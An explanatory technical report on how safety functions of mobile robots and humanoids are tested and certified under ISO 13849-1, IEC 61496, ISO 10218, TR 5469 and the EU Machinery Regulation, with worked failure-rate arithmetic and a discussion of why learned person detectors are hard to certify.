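A two-legged humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if a category 0 stop cuts its power while it is walking. Ding and colleagues call this the *fail-passive gap*. Machine safety has long been based on the assumption that a machine with no energy is safe, but a humanoid's safe state is standing upright, which takes power, sensors and working software.

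A Siemens team surrounded a Unitree G1 humanoid with ordinary certified safety equipment to find which part of the system established methods could not assess. The robot carried small cubes between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 m cell. If someone crossed a light curtain on the open side, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio, and the robot's walking software brought it to a balanced stand. Established methods can calculate the reliability of everything up to the radio. In a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine, the final step is handled by a pair of switches that cut the power, with about one dangerous failure in 690 million hours. The humanoid relies on its walking software instead, and nobody has a failure rate for that software.

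The certified parts were also quick. The light curtain took 11 milliseconds, and the other steps before the robot began to stop added 54 to 109 milliseconds. Stopping then took 0.3 to 1 second. Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds, in which a walking person covers 1.8 m. That total assumes the normal radio delay. If the delay is 192 milliseconds, the longest the system tolerates before it treats the connection as lost, the total rises to nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance to about 2 m. Both distances are longer than the cell's shorter side, and the humanoid may also be walking towards the person.

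How long a two-legged robot takes to stop depends partly on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it first has to put that foot down where it can balance. Stopping too suddenly can make it fall, so a shorter stopping time isn't always safer.

The team interrupted communication with the moving robot in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. By the formula from the section on pass marks, the true rate of falls could still be as high as 22%. The paper doesn't report the stopping distance at each speed or how often the robot stops needlessly.

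Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the balanced stand to stop category 1, but a robot that stays powered to remain upright seems closer to category 2, which the standard doesn't accept for emergency stops. ISO 25785-1, which is meant for robots that balance actively, will have to address this. Until then, a barrier that keeps people beyond the robot's falling distance protects them even if the walking software fails.

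### Asking a person

A person can wipe a lens, or look through another camera and recognise that the strange object ahead is a plastic sheet. Gao and colleagues note that reducing human interventions may save money, but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety. The robot should already be in a safe state when it asks for help, because nobody can guarantee an answer within the second or two that a moving robot has to react.

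Many robots may also need help at the same moment. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and driverless Waymo cars stalled at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that the outage caused so many requests that some answers were delayed. Such delays are more serious when several cars are waiting at the same junction, because together they can block an ambulance.

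A warehouse could have the same problem. Suppose 50 robots each request help once every five hours, and one operator needs two minutes per request, so the operator is busy for 20 minutes of every hour. If a power cut dims the lamps and all 50 robots request help at once, the last one waits 100 minutes. The manufacturer should therefore test the whole fleet with a fault that affects every robot at once, and decide in advance what a robot does if no answer comes. It might move slowly to the side of the aisle using its laser scanner, if the scanner still works.

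### Injecting the fault at the worst moment

A fallback that works in an empty aisle may fail when a person is close, so testers have to choose when the fault occurs. In simulated tests by Lee and colleagues, the unadapted policy succeeded 33.5% of the time when the image degraded a tenth of the way through the task, and 53.9% of the time when it degraded three-quarters of the way through.

Camera faults injected at random times easily miss the worst moment. Suppose a 60-second run contains a 0.2-second window in which losing the camera leads to a collision. A randomly timed fault hits that window in one of 300 runs on average, and a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 900 runs. Triggering the fault based on the robot's state is more efficient. For example, the test program could freeze the video when the robot is at full speed with its heaviest load and a mannequin on a rail is about to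 cross the aisle. The tester then repeats the run, moving the fault a tenth of a second earlier or later each time, and records the smallest distance to the mannequin.

For a humanoid, the trigger could be the moment one foot leaves the ground. Ding and colleagues plan to interrupt their humanoid while it walks, picks up a cube and puts one down, with 20 to 30 trials of each task. In the walking trials, they would also have to control the phase of the stride, because it determines the longest stopping time.

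The test should require the robot's own monitor to detect the fault. If the tester sends the stop command directly, the test measures only the braking and misses the delay before the alarm. In the example with the slow detector, the robot travelled 3 of its 3.9 m before the monitor detected anything. Separate trials should cover dust that weakens both the laser scanner and the camera, and mud that slides off the lens just after the robot has stopped. When the mud slides off, the robot must not drive away while someone is bending down to clean the lens.

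### Why stops have to be counted too

Zhong and colleagues argue that developers must report how often a robot uses its fallback alongside its collision rate, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping isn't useful. Stops also distort the collision rate. Suppose the warehouse robot hits one mannequin in 1,000 hours of operation with each of two software versions. It drives for 900 hours with the first version, but stops so often with the second that it drives for only 450. The robot therefore hits mannequins twice as often per hour of driving with the second version, and its collision rate will rise if a later update removes the needless stops.

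A useful report would give collisions per hour of driving, stops per hour, the share of stops that had a real cause, and how long each stop lasted. It should give these figures for several alarm thresholds, because a more sensitive monitor usually causes more stops and fewer collisions, and a buyer can judge the chosen setting only by comparing it with the alternatives.

Needless stops can be dangerous, for instance when a forklift is following close behind. A humanoid also risks falling every time it stops. If one stop in a hundred ended in a fall, a humanoid that stopped once an hour would fall about once every 100 hours, and most of those falls could come from false alarms.

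## How does a certifier decide that a camera-based safety function is good enough?

After the manufacturer has tested the warehouse robot's detection, alarms and fallbacks, someone must decide whether its test results justify letting the robot drive among people. EU law leaves this decision to the manufacturer for many machines and requires an outside body for some, but customers often want an independent certificate in either case. According to Memmesheimer and colleagues, outside assessors typically review the design documents or source code and also experiment on the machine itself. For a conventional safety function, the documents include a calculated failure rate. Such calculations work well for relays, processors and light curtains, but they don't cover a neural network's mistakes.

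### From a hazard to a failure rate

The calculation follows ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems. It starts from the risk assessment, in which the manufacturer considers how badly a hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. *EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, explains how these factors determine the required performance level (PL), from a for the smallest risks to e for the largest. The loaded warehouse robot could break someone's leg, and people walk in its aisles all day. The standard's chart therefore gives PL d if people can usually step aside, or PL e if the aisle is too narrow for that.

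ISO (2023) states that ISO 13849-1 does not prescribe performance levels (PLs) for particular applications. Standards for individual types of machine often do. For example, ISO 3691-4 requires PL d for the function that detects people in the path of a driverless truck.

PL d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A failure is dangerous if it keeps the safety function from working, so a fault that merely stops the robot for no reason doesn't count. Suppose the camera's electronics have a dangerous failure once in 50 years of operation on average. That is 2.3 failures per million hours, too many for PL d. The engineer can add self-tests, such as the check for frozen frames. Their *diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that they detect:

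DC = (rate of detected dangerous failures) / (rate of all dangerous failures)

If the self-tests detect 90% of these failures in time to stop the robot, 0.23 undetected failures per million hours remain, which is low enough. The standard's tables give a higher rate than this simple estimate because the self-test equipment can fail too.

The standard also sorts designs into *categories*. In categories B and 1, a single fault can disable the safety function. Category 2 adds regular self-tests. In category 3, the function still works after any single fault, usually because a second channel takes over. In category 4, it also still works after undetected faults build up. The designer of a two-channel system must also show that one event, such as a voltage surge, is unlikely to disable both channels.

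### What ISO 10218 asks of robot arms

ISO 10218 applies this method to industrial robots. Its 2011 edition usually required their safety functions to meet PL d with a category 3 design. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared that edition with the 2025 one and found that the newer edition has more detailed rules on functional safety, a new classification of robots, new cybersecurity requirements and a table for verifying each requirement.

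Part 1 of ISO 10218 treats an arm as partly completed machinery because it has no gripper or task yet, and part 2 covers the finished application. Part 1 excludes household robots, service robots that deal with the public, and applications on mobile platforms. The warehouse robot therefore falls under ISO 3691-4. ANSI, the US standards body, notes that makers of excluded robots can still use the safety principles in ISO 10218.

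Hartmann and colleagues describe the 2025 edition as an international document without mandatory regional endorsement, but according to CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European standards committee approved a European edition on 3 January 2025. That approval alone doesn't make it a harmonised standard.

ISO 10218 allows people and robot arms to share a space under *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot slows down as someone approaches. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, calculate the highest permitted speed with the formula from the previous section, after subtracting a 25 cm margin from the distance between robot and person. They use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, braking of 2.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.15 seconds. The arm may then move at up to 1.4 m/s towards a person 2 m away and 0.57 m/s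 towards a person 1 m away, and it must stop when the person is within 49 cm. A certifier can check this rule easily, but it protects people only if the sensor detects them and measures their distance correctly.

### How testers examine a protective camera

The IEC 61496 series covers devices that detect people without touching them, including light curtains and laser scanners. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022), numbered IEC TS 61496-4-3, extends the series to stereo cameras, which calculate distance from the difference between two views. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. Parma and colleagues credit the IEC specification with helping certified systems for tracking people reach the market.

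A stereo device of this kind monitors a fixed volume and switches the machine off when an object of a stated size enters. It must not *fail to danger*, meaning fail in a way that could let the machine keep running with someone inside.

| Condition | What testers use | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts | A 14 mm rod for a finger, tapered pieces for a hand, arm or leg, a ball up to 200 mm wide for a whole body | Detection at rest and at speeds up to 1.6 m/s |
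| Colour and contrast | Black, white and reflective pieces, and a grey piece on a grey background | Detection |
| Ordinary light | 100 to 1,500 lux | Normal operation |
| Extreme light | Lamps at 3,000 lux, light fading to darkness, direct sun at 100,000 lux (an analysis is enough for the sun) | No failure to danger |
| Covered window | An opaque 10 mm spot, then a complete cover | Full detection, or a stop within 5 seconds |
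| Thin obstacle in view | A dark rod, normally 5 mm thick | Full detection, or a stop |
| Long operation | 96 hours with the test piece in the zone | Continuous detection |

The device must detect the test piece with a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Showing this by testing alone would take about ten million trials without a miss, so the specification relies instead on the size of the measurement errors. If these follow a normal distribution, an error of more than five standard deviations in the dangerous direction occurs 2.9 times in ten million. A camera that measures distance with a standard deviation of 2 cm therefore needs a 10 cm border around its zone, plus an allowance for systematic errors. Anything it measures inside the border counts as detected.

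A few hundred measurements are enough to estimate the standard deviation of the errors, but not to confirm that the errors still follow a normal distribution at probabilities as low as one in a million. The figure for errors that rare therefore depends partly on knowledge of how stereo cameras work.

The specification is less exact about dirt. If dirt blinds the device completely, the machine must stop within the normal response time, but if dirt only weakens detection, the device has 5 seconds to respond. Which dirt tests to run, if any, depends on an analysis of the design. The 10 mm spot is a severe test for the small camera described in the section on blocked cameras, because it would black out 40% of the image width. But passing it doesn't show that the device would detect a 4 mm blob of mud.

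Five seconds would be too long for the warehouse robot, which travels 7.5 m in that time. The specification doesn't cover moving installations anyway, and outdoor use may need additional tests. The specification also excludes "complex classification" of the detected object, so the device stops the machine whether it detects a worker, a pallet or a dropped box.

That simplicity helps with scene occlusion. If a pallet inside the zone hides a worker, the device still stops the machine because it detects the pallet. A network that detects only people lacks this protection.

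Where the specification has gaps, it refers readers to IEC TS 62998-1, which covers safety-related sensors in general, including combinations of sensors. Memmesheimer and colleagues list it among the few documents that include information about children. IEC TS 62998-1 can apply to a sensor for which no part of IEC 61496 exists, but the manufacturer then has to define the objects, surroundings and tests, and the assessor has to judge whether those choices are adequate.

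The group that drafted IEC TS 61496-4-3 recommended independent expert review and considered these devices unsuitable for safety if nobody could establish a high level of confidence in them.

### Why a learned detector doesn't fit

A manufacturer that wants the network that recognises people to count as the safety function could try to show PL d by running the robot. It would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure for 95% confidence, assuming failures occur at a constant rate. This figure comes from the 3/n formula in the section on pass marks, with n as the number of hours.

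| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour must stay below | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one robot running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 million | 114 years |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 342 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 3,420 years |

A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would collect 3 million hours in 125 days. But those robots would be driving among people before anyone knew whether they were safe. With a software update every three months, no version would run long enough. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The hours also count only if someone would have noticed a failure. When the detector misses a worker who happens to step aside, the robot's log may contain nothing unusual.

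Testing on a dedicated lane is hardly quicker. If the robot approaches people 200 times in an eight-hour shift, or 25 times an hour, PL d allows fewer than one missed person in 25 million approaches. Showing that requires 75 million approaches without a miss, which would take 142 years at one a minute, day and night.

The maker of a light curtain doesn't have to run 3 million hours of trials, because its engineers can calculate the failure rate from data on components that have been in use for decades. ISO 13849-1 doesn't require a measured failure rate for mistakes in ordinary software either. It requires the developer to specify what the program must do, review the code, and test it against the specification.

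A network is hard to assess in this way. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists the lack of a prior specification and the limits of test coverage among the problems. Nobody can specify in pixels what every person looks like. The training images serve as the specification instead, and according to the report, the model is wrong if they leave out important cases. Reading the source code doesn't help an assessor much, since the network's behaviour depends mainly on its learned weights.

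A manufacturer could therefore correctly calculate PL d for the camera, the cable and the processor while the network running on this hardware misses one person in a hundred. At 25 approaches an hour, the network would miss one person every four hours, a rate 250,000 times the PL d limit. A buyer who finds "PL d" on a data sheet should ask which function it covers.

### Keeping the network out of the safety function

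The simplest solution is to let the network steer and have a certified sensor stop the robot. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the catalogue page for TR 5469, lists this as one of three cases the report covers, along with AI inside the safety function and AI as a tool for designing one.

The separation lets the manufacturer retrain the network every month without changing the evidence for the stop, provided that the robot's speed, load and braking stay the same. It also limits what the certifier has to examine, which matters because learned policies are far from ready for such an examination. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) rated 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction of them. A language model helped with the ratings, so individual scores may be wrong,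 but they checked the method against expert judgements.

A sensor that can't tell a worker from a box stops or slows the robot for both. Cautious assumptions about people also slow the robot. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm that repeated a task near a moving person for 15,000 seconds. The arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and finished 41 laps when it followed the formula for speed and separation monitoring, which assumes that the person keeps walking towards it. One version that could swerve and took the person's acceleration into account finished 994 laps, though it strayed from its planned path.

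On the real arm, that approach used a camera system to locate 18 points on the person's body and a second sensor to check the position. The speed gain came partly from putting more perception into the safety function. Manufacturers will keep facing this choice, since a robot with more data about the people around it can work faster, but its certifier has more to verify.

A separate stop also leaves some hazards uncovered, such as a robot arm dropping a heavy pan or swinging a knife while everyone is outside the monitored zone. The certifier has to check that the stop covers every hazard in the risk assessment, and that it doesn't share a camera, power supply or computer with the part it supervises.

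### Making the problem smaller

The manufacturer can also reduce the risk until a lower performance level is enough. If the warehouse robot drives at 0.3 m/s with a soft bumper and a light load, a collision may cause only a bruise. With slight injuries, frequent exposure and a good chance that the person can step aside, the chart in ISO 13849-1 gives PL b instead of PL d. The required failure-free running time falls from 3 million hours to 300,000, which 100 robots could complete in about four months.

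Restricting the operating conditions makes the detector's task easier. The operator could keep visitors out, install even lighting and give every worker a bright vest. The detector then has to recognise only a few kinds of clothing, and testers can cover a larger share of the conditions it will encounter.

But these restrictions have to hold every day. Sooner or later a delivery driver will walk in without a vest, and a detector tuned to vests may be particularly likely to miss the driver. Locked gates keep people out more dependably than signs. The slow robot also delivers less, so a buyer may be tempted to raise its speed limit after the assessor has left, and the manufacturer has to prevent that.

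### Arguing the whole case

A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, lists topics the argument must cover and requires an independent assessment. It sets no overall pass mark, such as a number of failure-free miles. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, deals with a system's machine-learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage the developer produces evidence for a specific claim, such as that the training images include workers in dark coats in dim aisles.

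This approach lets the manufacturer combine pieces of evidence that would be too weak alone. To reach PL d at 25 approaches an hour, the warehouse robot may miss no more than one person in 25 million approaches. Suppose the network misses one person in 1,000 and a laser scanner misses one in 25,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 25 million approaches, which is right at the limit. Showing each rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 approaches without a miss for the network and 75,000 for the scanner, compared with 75 million to show the combined rate directly.

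This argument holds only if the two sensors fail independently. If dust blinds both in one approach in a million, that cause alone produces 25 dangerous failures per million hours. Preparing a safety case raises this possibility, which might otherwise be overlooked. The manufacturer would then have to show by separate tests that such an event is much rarer, or that the robot detects the dust and stops.

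A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An assessor of the warehouse robot should therefore look for evidence against each claim, such as test conditions the manufacturer dropped, and should not work for the team that wrote the argument.

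Two competent assessors may still disagree about whether results from 3,000 approaches in one warehouse apply to another. A performance level at least gives them a specific number to discuss. Even so, a safety case is the most promising of these options for a learned detector, because it can cover the training data, the restrictions on use and the second sensor, and it records the untested assumptions.

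### TR 5469 and its successor

Assessors would have an easier task if a standard specified which evidence to expect, and TR 5469 is a first attempt at this. It classifies AI technologies by how well existing functional-safety standards can cover them, and classifies uses of AI by their effect on the system. If a model is based on a known physical relationship, its developer may be able to show that it meets those standards. For other models, which would include a network that recognises people, the report divides the work into collecting data, training the model and running it, with acceptance criteria for each stage. It also describes supervising functions that keep an AI system within safe limits, and the use of several different models in parallel.

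The report contains advice but no requirements. A company can't get certified against it alone, according to the certification firm Nemko Digital's page *ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024*. The report's successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope has not changed. The series was still in development in 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of the part with worked examples ended on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

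A finished specification could make assessments more consistent by settling which data records, tests and monitors a manufacturer must present, but it still will not supply the missing failure rate. Until the specification is finished, a certifier who follows TR 5469 has a useful checklist but must decide how much of each item is enough.

### When the law requires an outside body

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of self-evolving safety components, even if the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (see the section on laws). If a machine has such a system built in, the assessment covers only that system. A *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work, carries out the assessment. The manufacturer can have it examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each machine.

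A person detector that continues to learn in the warehouse clearly belongs in this group. It is also the hardest kind to certify, because its behaviour gradually changes from what was tested. TR 5469 warns that continued learning undermines verification for this reason. The law is unclear on whether a detector that the manufacturer trained once and then froze also belongs in the group. A manufacturer who reads "self-evolving" narrowly and assesses the detector without a third party risks having to withdraw the robot if the authorities read the term broadly.

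The frozen detector may need assessment by an outside body for another reason. The Regulation's second list of products includes protective devices that detect people. Their makers may assess them without an outside body only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. IEC published its rules for stereo cameras as a technical specification, which is less settled than a full standard, so the maker of a separately sold camera device may find no harmonised standard to rely on.

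If a certified laser scanner is the robot's only safety function for detecting people, the question about self-evolving behaviour doesn't apply to that function. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the network out of the safety function.

### What existing certificates cover

Certified camera devices have been on sale for years. Pilz's SafetyEYE monitored a work area from above with three cameras and reached PL d. SICK's safeVisionary2, which measures distance by timing reflected light, reaches PL c and is small enough for a mobile robot. PL c is too low for the main person detection on a driverless truck, but the camera can add protection, for instance by detecting objects above the flat beam of the truck's scanner. Both products detect that something occupies a space, and their performance levels don't cover recognising a person in a picture.

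A more recent certificate covers the MR-1, a robot arm that senses people nearby. The testing company SGS Fimko certified it to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, according to Mantis Robotics' press release *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026). The arm moves at up to 10 m/s, carries 5 kg and works without a fence. Built-in sensors measure the distance to moving objects, and the arm adjusts its speed accordingly. Mantis states that all of the arm's safety features meet PL d.

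Mantis advertises the arm's "Physical AI", but the release doesn't state that a learned model performs any of the certified functions. The phrase "range-based object detection" suggests that the safety function measures distance and doesn't need to recognise people. The release gives no detection range, stopping distance, results with dirty sensors or edition of ISO 10218-1. Mantis also reports 47 safety functions, compared with 17 in common robots, but this count is weak evidence of safety because one missing function can matter more than 30 extra ones.

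ISO 10218-1 covers the arm by itself. A company that fits a sharp tool or puts the arm next to a press has to assess the finished application under ISO 10218-2. The CE mark is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets EU law, even when an outside body has taken part in the assessment.

These products show that distance measurement can meet the requirements, which is useful for manufacturers who use a separate sensor. None of them shows that a certifier has accepted a neural network's recognition of people as a PL d safety function on a robot.

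### Robots that must balance

A humanoid needs more than a certified sensor, because stopping safely also depends on the software that keeps the robot upright. IEEE (2025) points out that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without power. BSI describes the resulting gap: ISO 3691-4 excludes industrial robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

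The planned ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO's project page, *Robotics*, listed it as a committee draft in June 2026. The draft covers robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and leaves out robots that a person steers continuously. Part 2 will cover complete applications. As of August 2026, no published safety standard covered this type of machine, according to *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots*.

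Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told an industry conference that the committee aims to publish its standard around May 2028, ZDNet Korea reported. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. The 36-month schedule, which Franklin called fast for a standard, began when the project was approved in May 2025. The committee has also set up a group on data sets for humanoids, and she expects it to discuss the data needed to make AI-driven humanoids safe and reliable.

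A manufacturer that wants to sell a factory humanoid before then has to build its safety argument from general standards. It can use ISO 12100 for the risk assessment and ISO 13849-1 for the sensors and the stop signal, but it still lacks a failure rate for the walking software. Ding and colleagues found the same gap in the Siemens test cell.

ISO 25785-1 will not cover a humanoid that serves customers in a shop, even after 2028. Its maker would use the new edition of ISO 13482 instead. ISO's *Robotics* page for service robots listed that edition as being in its final approval phase in June 2026.
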